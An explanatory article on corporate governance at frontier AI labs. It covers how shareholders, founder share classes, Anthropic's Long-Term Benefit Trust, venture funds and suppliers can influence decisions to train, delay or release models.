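# Shareholders in AI Companies and Their Influence on Safety Decisions

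## What shareholders can decide, and how it reaches safety decisions

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Founders, employees, venture capital funds and chip suppliers own shares in these labs. Members of the public have also been able to buy shares in Anthropic since it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

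A lab's safety-relevant decisions are those that change the risk it creates, such as whether to train a more powerful model, whether to release it, who may use it and how much to spend on safety work. Caution can cost money, at least in the short run, and shareholders bear much of that cost. But they almost never vote on a model, and their formal say is indirect. They elect directors, who appoint a chief executive, whose staff train and release the models.

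### What comes with a share

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it gives its holder a set of rights. The lab's computers and models belong to the company itself, so someone who owns one share in a hundred does not own a hundredth of them. The company's lawyers can divide a shareholder's rights among different people.

Most investors buy shares for the economic rights, which are claims on profits, on the proceeds if the company is sold, and on any growth in value. Voting rights let shareholders vote on directors and on major changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that sets out the classes of shares and their powers. Anthropic has moved far from the simplest model, in which every share carries one vote and an equal portion of the profits, so whoever invests the most money has the most say.

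A large investor may also negotiate for a board seat, meaning the right to choose a particular director. Unlike ordinary shareholders, directors attend board meetings, read the board's papers and vote on the company's business. A board observer attends and usually sees the papers, but has no vote. In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who choose some of the company's directors. At the same time it created a board seat for investors in its latest and later funding rounds, so that they would also be represented. Those investors could choose the director but not give them orders. All directors owe the same duties to the company and its shareholders.

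Information rights entitle a holder to accounts, notices or other company information, and they matter most in private companies, which publish little. The trust also has information rights, since Anthropic must warn it in advance of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Early in October 2026, loops was still complaining that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Less than three weeks later, the agreement appeared among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's stock market filing, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Listing a company therefore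 gives outsiders more information, but more about some subjects than others.

A protective provision is a stronger right, because it bars the company from taking a listed action without the consent of certain investors. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter had something close to one. For matters listed in a private agreement, the company needed the approval of either 61% of its directors or the one director elected by the holders of preferred shares. Preferred shares are the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, and they typically have priority over ordinary shares when the company pays out. By October 2026 little of this remained in the charter beyond some protection against dilution, as loops read it, though the private investors' agreement probably held more. Anthropic's 2023 announcement also used the term "protective provisions" for the trust's notice rights, which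 let the trust hear about certain actions in advance but not block them.

### From a shareholder's vote to a model's release

When Anthropic decides whether to release a trained model or keep testing it, it starts with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Before each release, an internal team also analyses what the model could do for a cyberattacker. These assessments can lead Anthropic to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

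The board oversees management and has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders sit above the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traced this chain from the share register down to individual content filters and found that the trust exerts its influence mainly by choosing directors and offering advice. According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy.

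There is one narrow exception. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely on the argument that its system adds relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already create, the policy requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report. This is the closest that any holder of an Anthropic share comes to voting on a model, though the trust's power here comes from a company policy, not from the share it owns. Sharma also sees a gap here, and says investors should ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that the approvals come before the release.

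Shareholder power is slow because this chain is long. Shareholders who think a release is reckless, or a delay wasteful, cannot reverse it and can only try to change who makes the next decision. Their power can still matter before any vote, because directors and chief executives have reason to consider the wishes of those who can remove them. This influence is hard to measure because it leaves few traces.

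### Four routes of influence

Shareholders can influence a lab by electing or removing directors, withholding consent, supplying or refusing money, and selling their shares or threatening to sell. Each of these can push the lab towards caution or speed, depending on what the shareholder wants.

Shareholders' strongest formal power is electing and removing directors, since a board can replace the chief executive. Anthropic relied on this power when it designed the trust. The company's 2023 announcement gives the example of trustees ensuring that its leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, despite the temptation to put being first to market above everything else. The trustees would do this by choosing the board and would leave the evaluations to the company.

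Investors can block only the actions that require their consent. These are usually corporate matters, such as issuing new shares or selling the company, and do not normally include releasing a model. Consent rights therefore affect safety indirectly. For example, an investor who can block a funding round might agree to it in return for a faster product schedule or, less often, a slower one.

Few companies can finance the computing power a lab needs from their own revenue, so anyone able to supply or refuse funds has leverage even without a vote. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model and revenue fell short as a result, some of that money could in principle arrive later or not at all. The contract creates this risk, but it is not evidence that Google has applied pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO*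 (Zinner, 2026) likewise notes that suppliers hold contractual rights that their shares do not give them, but that the existence of those rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The force of an investor's threat to refuse funding also depends on how badly the lab needs the money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale alongside it. Zinner puts the company's contracted bills for the year from October 2026 at about $70.7 billion, so no single investor could leave it short of cash in that period. It is less secure over a longer period, because its total commitments come to roughly $900 billion. Sharma advises boards to work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay, arguing that a company with no money set aside for a pause has already tilted the decision towards release.

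Leaving is the bluntest of the four. A shareholder in a listed company can sell, and if enough others do the same, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive to raise capital and reduces the value of employees' stock. Buyers are harder to find in a private company, so the threat tends to come from people whose departure would hurt the company in other ways, especially staff. The standard example is OpenAI, whose board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the firing were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Neither the employees nor the investors had a vote on who sat on the board, so anyone who looked only at voting rights would have predicted the wrong outcome.

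### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in it.

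This gives an ordinary board room for caution. Directors who hold back a model can argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Lawyers have long debated whether directors may also accept the cost of a delay that protects outsiders but never benefits the company. Anthropic declined to take a side in 2023, but observed that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that many directors receive part of their pay in shares. It concluded that every important way of holding directors accountable pushes them towards the shareholders' financial interests, whatever the law allows.

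A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a wider duty written into it. Its directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of its prospectus before the sale. (A prospectus is the document that a company must give to investors when it offers them shares.)

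Directors have to balance all three interests, but the law does not tell them how much of one to give up for another. As a result, this corporate form permits caution but does very little to compel it. A board that delays a model at great expense can defend its decision against angry investors, which is the protection people usually have in mind when they praise the form. A board that releases the same model quickly can also defend itself, by pointing to the model's benefits or the need to stay in business.

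Enforcement is weaker still. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, so a member of the public who thinks that a lab has betrayed its purpose cannot. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation code also requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a wealthy individual or a small fund could easily afford. Winning would be hard, because under Section 365 directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Shareholders may also have little reason to sue for more caution, since they would be asking a court to make the company spend what is partly their own money.

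Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that the corporate form alone leaves directors accountable only to shareholders, and gave this as its reason for adding the trust. Outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must meet much stricter requirements than those in the Delaware code. Sharma reports that an investor or group must own at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them continuously for a year, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Reuters put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so such a stake would cost roughly $100 billion, even after excluding nonvoting shares. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company also have enforcement rights, and everyone else has to rely on one of them to act.

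### Anthropic's board after the listing

Anthropic shows how far a company can separate these rights. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, in an offering of 980 million shares, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). All of them were Class A shares, one of five classes. The terms are on the cover page of the Anthropic prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
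|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share; 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
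| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The percentages for Classes A and F are shares of the general vote, which covers most of what shareholders decide. Class T is separate from that vote and concerns only the trust's own board seats. As Popular AI warns, adding the two powers together would be a mistake. Between them, the founders' company and the trust can elect every director.

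The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats. If every public shareholder backed a candidate who promised faster releases and the founders backed someone else, the founders' single share would win by 50.1 to 49.9, as long as most of the founders agreed on how to vote it. Their Class A shares would widen the margin. Even an investor who bought the entire $81 billion offering would not gain control of a seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote.

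The trust fills the other four. The prospectus's cover page describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, which means at least four of the seven seats, so the accounts that give the trust three must be wrong. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus, assigns three seats to the general vote and four to the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also has the trust choosing four of seven.

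The lower figure probably has two origins. The first is an outdated design. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's advisers, describes a five-seat board on which the trust would at first choose one director and eventually three. The second is a limit on the trust's power over the fourth seat. When the trust names a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust can therefore choose four directors, three on its own authority and one subject to that check.

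The check matters because the nominating committee includes an Anthropic executive. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but the trust's hold over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If the three directors the founders elect sided with a fourth whom the employees had backed, they would outvote the trust's remaining three. This is presumably what Mowshowitz (2026) means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by writing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

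In late October 2026 the board had six members and one vacancy. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the three seats outside the trust's control. By loops's count, the trust's directors were Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and the trust could also fill the vacancy, which Jay Kreps had left when he resigned in May. That left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had no working majority while its fourth seat was empty.

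## Founders who keep control

Founders often hold several kinds of power at once. As owners, they vote on directors and on changes such as mergers. As executives, they run the company, which at an AI lab includes decisions to train and release models. Dario Amodei, for example, could break ties on Anthropic's board because he was its chief executive, and he would have had that power even if he had owned no shares. A founder may also be someone staff and investors would follow to another company.

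A founder may hold power through the chief executive's job, voting shares and the loyalty of staff, and can lose one of these while keeping the others. A board can quickly dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot take away that person's shares or make the staff loyal to a successor. A founder who sells every share may remain chief executive for years. The job affects safety most directly because the chief executive helps decide whether a model is ready. Votes matter mainly because they determine who can remove the chief executive.

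### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

Founders begin with all of a company's shares and sell parts of the company to raise money. If every share carries one vote, they lose their majority once they own less than half, and AI labs need so much money that this tends to happen early. Many technology companies keep their founders in control with dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founders keep shares with more votes, often ten each.

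Suppose the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes against one for everybody else's. Their part of the total vote is then

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

which is more than half whenever *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, founders who own just over 9.1% of the company can win every ordinary vote.

But the extra votes belong to particular shares, and a founder who sells or gives away those shares usually loses the extra votes. Founders with 10% of a company and ten votes a share would have 52.6% of the vote. If they gave away four-fifths of their shares, they would have 2% of the company and about 17% of the vote. Anthropic's founders faced this problem because each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg.

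### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic dealt with this by separating the founders' votes from the size of their stake. Its leaders had no extra votes until the listing. In September 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, an article on the news site The Information, reported the plan to change that and described its aim as helping to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. Another article from the site, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, compares the design to that of the software company Palantir, whose three founders together control just under half of the votes as long as they keep a minimum stake.

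Anthropic's single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a private company with seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus it filed in October, the share carries 50.1% of the general vote but no economic rights, so it pays no dividend and gives the founders nothing if someone buys the company. Popular AI points out that Anthropic can also issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the 50.1%.

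The members decide by majority how to vote the share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven can therefore direct it, and no founder can do so alone. If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left, the other six divide three against three over a proposal, and 60% of the Class A votes favour it, then 60% of the Class F votes also go in favour and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, who include the founders themselves. This should be rare while there are seven members, because they can deadlock only if somebody abstains.

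The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. If only three founders were left and the majority rule still applied, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote.

To keep a say, a founder must also keep a small fraction of their shares. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part, which implies a minimum of 2% of the original holding. For a founder with 240 million shares, that minimum is 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83.

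Each founder can also name a confidential, ranked list of successors, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. How long this could prolong the arrangement depends on whether successors count towards the minimum of three. They probably do not, because Lichtenberg's account refers to the seven founders themselves and, according to KSL, the share ends once most of the co-founders have gone.

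When the share ends, Class A holders will have the entire general vote, but they will not be able to replace the board quickly. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Companies once favoured this arrangement, called a staggered board, as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. The trust would still choose its majority of Anthropic's board.

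### What the seven founders own

Lichtenberg reports from the filing that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion together. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, a subsidiary it set up for charitable spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced the fund, also gives 5%. The company therefore had roughly 16.9 billion shares, and the founders owned about 9.9% of them.

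| The founders' joint holding | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gifts under the pledge | 1.68 billion | 9.9% | $139 billion |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 2.0% | $28 billion |
| At the implied minimum, after giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.2% | $2.8 billion |

These percentages are estimates, because "about 5%" is rounded and the listing created new shares. If Anthropic issued shares at $83 to raise the whole $117 billion it expected to keep, it added about 1.4 billion shares, and the founders' joint stake fell to around 9.2%. Dario Amodei's stake comes to about 1.4% on the larger estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that a person close to the company put his stake at about 2% before the filing. Even 2% would be among the smallest stakes of any founder and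 chief executive to take a company public in recent decades.

Once the founders have kept their pledge, they will hold about 2% of the company's economic rights but 50.1% of its general vote. Critics of dual-class shares usually object to this kind of gap because controllers with little money at stake lose little if they run the business badly. People who worry about safety may welcome it, since it also means a founder gains less from rushing out a model.

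Each founder holds nearly $20 billion in shares and would still hold about $4 billion after making the pledged gifts. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. A 1% rise in the share price adds about $200 million to his holding, or eleven times that year's pay. He may still want a high price even for the shares he intends to give away, because they could then fund more good causes.

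### Musk, Zuckerberg and Murati

At Meta, which trains its own large models, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the company and controls about 61% of the vote. His shares carry ten votes each, so his share of the vote is close to what the formula above gives. He is also chief executive and chairs the board. Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but none can pass without his support.

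Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger than that of Anthropic's founders. Unlike them, he has an enormous financial stake as well as control, and he does not need to persuade three colleagues before using that control. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so whoever controls SpaceX now also controls a frontier lab. Before the merger, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX has since gone public in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

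The newer labs have in some respects given founders more control. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports from that year, her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Members of the founding team reportedly hold shares that carry 100 votes each and have let Murati vote those shares for them. Controlling the board gives a founder more direct influence over safety decisions than controlling shareholder votes, because directors can vote on the company's business, not just on who its directors should be.

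A founder with voting control can still lose the researchers the company depends on. In January 2026, several members of the founding team, including the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, left for OpenAI.

### Sam Altman's power at OpenAI

Altman's power at OpenAI has rested on his role as chief executive, his fundraising, and the personal loyalty of many of its staff. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received no shares when it restructured in October 2025.

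Sam Altman had no votes to stop OpenAI's board from dismissing him in November 2023, but he had enough support among staff and investors to return within days. A Class F share might have let him keep hostile directors off the board, but it could not have produced the staff's threats to resign in support of him.

Altman's case also complicates the idea that founders hurry because of their shares. Someone with no stake in a lab does not directly get richer when its valuation rises, but he may still hurry because he wants to be first or believes the world will be better off if his company is. Altman has also owned shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit, so he had some financial interest in OpenAI even without equity in it.

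### The case for founder control

Supporters of founder control argue that outside investors want a return. An investor who sees a lab hold back a finished model will ask what the delay is costing, and may try to replace the people responsible. On this view, the founders of a lab such as Anthropic started it partly because they feared what the technology could do, and they care more about the danger than later investors do. If the founders control the votes, they can accept the cost of caution without losing their jobs.

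Anthropic makes much the same case in its filing, which calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even over the long term, and that this might lower the value of Class A shares. An expensive delay could be one such decision.

Founder control does little for safety if investors were not pressing for speed, or if shareholder votes are not what prevents founders from making cautious decisions. It does harm if the founders are the ones in a hurry.

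### Whether outside shareholders are the danger

Some shareholders push for more caution, even though investors have an obvious reason to prefer revenue this year to revenue next year. At Meta, whose founder had the votes to ignore them, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post. Child safety on social networks is a different problem from catastrophic risk, and the activists might also have lost under one share, one vote, since large funds often side with management.

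The Class F share may also add little to Amodei's security as chief executive, because Anthropic's trust already protected him fairly well from public shareholders. Without the share, impatient investors could have won at most the three board seats that the trust does not fill. They would not have had a majority, so they could not have replaced him with someone who would release models faster.

The founders' voting share matters more for a sale of the company. Under Delaware law, a merger or charter amendment normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can block a sale even if the trust's directors and every outside shareholder want it. That could prevent a cautious lab from being sold to a careless buyer, but it could also stop a board from merging with a more cautious rival. The share therefore gives the founders power over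 the trust's directors as well as over investors, while arguments about shareholder pressure cover only the power over investors.

### Whether founders care more about risk

There is some evidence that Anthropic's founders take safety seriously. The Jerusalem Post reports that they left OpenAI in 2020 and have at times broken with other companies over safety. Amodei was also among the first chief executives in the industry to call for a slowdown. A promise to give away 80% of a fortune is unusual too, but it is stronger evidence of generosity than of how anyone judges risk.

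Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, was less reassured. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone, and that its core plan is to use AI to speed up AI development because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A prospectus is partly a sales document and lawyers write most of it, so its tone is weak evidence of what the seven founders privately believe, but the business plan is harder to dismiss. If the founders think that falling behind would be a disaster for safety, they may use their freedom from investors to go faster.

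Founders can sincerely believe that the world is safer if the most careful company reaches powerful AI first, and that theirs is the most careful company. A founder who believes both can argue for speed on safety grounds, and nobody inside the firm has much reason to contradict them. This makes a founder's ambition harder to recognise than an investor's push to release a model by the end of the quarter.

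The legal form of a founder's control does not show whether the founder is cautious or impatient. Zuckerberg and Musk have more secure control than any individual at Anthropic, and people do not have to be concerned about AI risk to receive shares with extra votes. The published terms of the Class F share do not require the founders to vote for caution either, so any protection it offers depends on who the members are.

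The choice of members for the Founder LLC can look rather arbitrary. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, helps lead its experimental products team, and in July 2026 signed an open letter on AI from industry insiders to the US government. Dina reports that Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of the LLC and has no say over its vote. His exclusion may have an ordinary explanation, since Amodei was already speaking of seven co-founders in 2024. Still, a long record at the company and public concern about AI were not enough to earn him a place.

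Succession weakens the argument further. Investors can study the seven founders' records and decide whether to trust them, but the names of potential successors are confidential, so nobody outside the company can judge whether they care about safety. Confidentiality does have benefits, because a public ranking could start a contest among senior staff, and outsiders would know whom to court. A successor would also inherit the influence without having taken the early risks that supposedly showed a founder's commitment.

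### Whether votes let founders act on their concern

Founders make most safety decisions as executives. Anthropic's delay of a large training run in late 2026, for instance, was a management decision, and the Class F share gave nobody the power to make it. The share does make founders less afraid of what shareholders might do after such a decision.

Founders who keep voting control still face other pressures. Competitors can take customers during a delay, and lenders and suppliers expect payment regardless of who holds the votes. Employees whose savings are in the company's shares may resent a falling price, and a founder who needs more money must still find people willing to provide it. Voting control removes one source of pressure but not these, which is probably why it affects safety less than its supporters and critics tend to assume.

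The Jerusalem Post's report contrasts Anthropic, where power is spread among colleagues, with SpaceX, where it is concentrated in one man. Requiring four of Anthropic's seven founders to agree offers some protection against a single founder's bad judgement or sudden change of heart. How much depends on whether the seven think independently. Two are brother and sister, some have known each other for more than a decade, and all left the same employer at about the same time to start the company, so they may well make the same mistake.

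### Who can remove a founder

Investors in an ordinary company can eventually remove a founder who has become reckless. Control shares take away that power, however careful or careless the founder is. Zuckerberg has enough votes at Meta to choose the board that is supposed to supervise him, and Musk has enough to do the same at SpaceX. If either decided to release a dangerous model, other shareholders could complain, sell or sue, but none of these would reliably stop the release.

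The trust's majority on Anthropic's board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, a check that neither Meta nor SpaceX has. The check is weaker than it looks because employees may have a say over one of the trust's four seats. If the directors dismissed Amodei, they would still face a shareholder vote that his co-founders control and a staff that might prefer him to the board.

How much founder control helps safety depends heavily on whether anyone outside the founding group can still act against the founders. If nobody can, the public has to rely on the founder being cautious now and staying cautious for decades, through changes in wealth, health and opinion. An outside check may let founders resist investors without leaving them free to do whatever they like. Anthropic comes closer to this arrangement than the other companies do, but no one has yet tested it by trying to remove a founder.

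### What returns on dual-class shares measure

Founders who want extra votes can cite data on stock market listings. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has collected several decades of data on American listings. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had more than one class of share. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also tracked the shares of technology companies that had listed since 1980 for three years after each listing. Those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points.

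This large gap does not show that founder control caused the better returns. Investors dislike giving up votes, so the companies that can get them to do so tend to be in high demand, and might have done well with any share structure. Still, Ritter's figures make it hard to argue that founder control usually hurts shareholders badly.

Share returns are almost no evidence about safety, because a share price reflects gains and losses to the owners. If a lab releases a risky model and suffers no consequences, its shareholders earn a good return and the data don't show the risk. If the model injures strangers, the price falls only as far as investors expect the company to pay for it. A lab that delays a model for good reasons may have a worse return than a rival that doesn't. Three years is also a short time to observe the rare, very large accidents that most concern people who study AI risk,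 and no sample of past technology listings contains one.

A better test would compare what founder-controlled labs and other labs did when caution would hurt their business. But only a handful of frontier labs exist, and they differ in leaders, finances and rivals as well as in who holds the votes.

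## Venture funds and other financial investors

AI labs need outside money long before they earn much revenue, and it usually comes from venture capital funds. A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, buys stakes in young companies, and normally has about ten years to sell the stakes and return the proceeds. Its managers typically keep about a fifth of the profit. Venture funds are financial investors, which means they buy shares mainly for the return. Unlike chip makers and cloud companies, they don't also sell products or services to the lab. As funding rounds have grown into the tens of billions of dollars, hedge funds, large investment groups and state-owned funds have started investing too.

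### What a fund gets for its money

Venture funds nearly always buy preferred shares. The legal scholar Gad Weiss sets out the usual terms in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). The main economic term is the liquidation preference, the right to receive a fixed amount, usually the sum originally invested, from a sale of the company before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The fund can instead convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones and take its proportion of the sale price.

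Suppose a fund pays $100 million for 10% of a company and is the only holder of preferred shares. If the company sells for $300 million, the fund takes its $100 million back, because 10% of the price would be only $30 million. If the company sells for $5 billion, the fund converts its shares to common stock and receives $500 million. At any price between $100 million and $1 billion, the fund receives $100 million, so it makes a profit only if the company sells for more than $1 billion.

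A fund that leads a large round usually gets the right to elect a director, while smaller investors may get only a board observer or regular financial reports. Founders tend to control the board at the start. After several rounds, founders and investors often hold equal numbers of seats, with another director to break ties, and later the investors may hold a majority. Investors can usually veto certain major decisions well before they have a majority.

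Much of the detail is in an investors' rights agreement, a private contract between the company and its investors. It typically covers what information the company must supply and who may invest in later funding rounds, and it may list board decisions that need the vote of the investors' director. Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state for a fee, but they can't order this agreement. Outsiders may therefore know that investors elect a director without knowing what that director can block.

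Funds also rarely provide all their money at once. Under staged financing, a company receives enough to reach its next goal and then has to raise more. The finance scholar William Sahlman, whom Weiss quotes, called this "the key to the relationship" between entrepreneur and investor.

### Why a fund may prefer the faster strategy

Most startups fail, so a fund relies on a few enormous successes to make up for the rest. For example, a fund might invest $100 million in each of ten companies, aiming to triple its clients' $1 billion. If seven of the companies return nothing and two return what they cost, the tenth has to return $2.8 billion.

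If the tenth company is an AI lab choosing between two strategies, the fund's view of them might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Slow and careful | Fast and risky |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fund's stake pays off | 90% | 20% |
| Value of the stake if it does | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Average value to the fund | $450 million | $600 million |
| Chance of an accident that costs outsiders $20 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
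| Average cost to outsiders | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Average value to the fund and outsiders together | $350 million | −$400 million |

The fast strategy is worth more to the fund on average, and only it could produce $2.8 billion. A fund that badly needed that amount might choose the fast strategy even if its chance of success were 10% and its average value only $300 million. An employee whose savings were all invested in the lab would probably prefer the 90% chance of a smaller gain.

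Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, keeps the accident from affecting the fund's choice. People whom the lab harms can sue it, but if the damages exceed what the lab owns, they cannot collect the rest from the fund. In the example, the accident happens only when the stake is already worthless, so the fund loses the same $100 million whether or not anyone outside the lab is hurt.

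Limited liability protects shareholders less when the lab is rich. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count. It could have paid $20 billion in damages, and its shareholders would have borne the loss. Investors' calculations therefore differ most from society's at labs with little money, and for disasters too large for any company to pay for. The example also assumes that the faster strategy is more dangerous, but some delays may not reduce the danger.

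### Weiss's argument about the next round

A preference for speed matters only if the fund can do something about it. Weiss argues that it can, even at a lab where investors have no control over the board. The argument has four premises:

1. A young lab spends more than it earns and receives its funding in rounds, so it depends more on its investors as its cash runs down.
2. It cannot easily replace them. If the existing investors, who know the company best, decline to put in more, others take this as a bad sign and offer worse terms or nothing.
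3. Investors can therefore attach conditions to the next round, and one of these could be the early release of a product that is not yet safe.
4. Directors who care only about society would still sometimes accept, because a useful product with some avoidable risk is better than no product.

Weiss supports the last premise with a small model. Let *V* be the net value to society of a product released now. A further safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product slightly less profitable. The investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately. If *V* is 5, the directors give in and release a product worth 5 instead of one worth 15. If *V* is −5, they refuse and the company closes, so society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. If *V* is −15, the threat makes no difference, because the product would do net harm even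 with the feature.

In general, society loses 10 from the threat if *V* is at least zero, *V* + 10 if *V* is between −10 and zero, and nothing if *V* is below −10. Good directors prevent the release of harmful products in all of these cases, but they can't prevent the loss. Weiss adds that only directors determined to minimise risk above all else could ignore the pressure completely, and that such directors would also do harm by blocking useful products.

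The model's weakest point is the investor's threat to let the lab close. An investor who did so would lose its own stake over a feature that, in the model, costs only a little profit. A fund with many other holdings can survive that loss more easily than the lab can, which gives the threat some force, but a fund would rarely want to carry it out. Milder demands, such as a smaller research budget or an earlier launch date, seem more likely. The forced early release is also a hypothetical, not something a named fund has done to a frontier lab.

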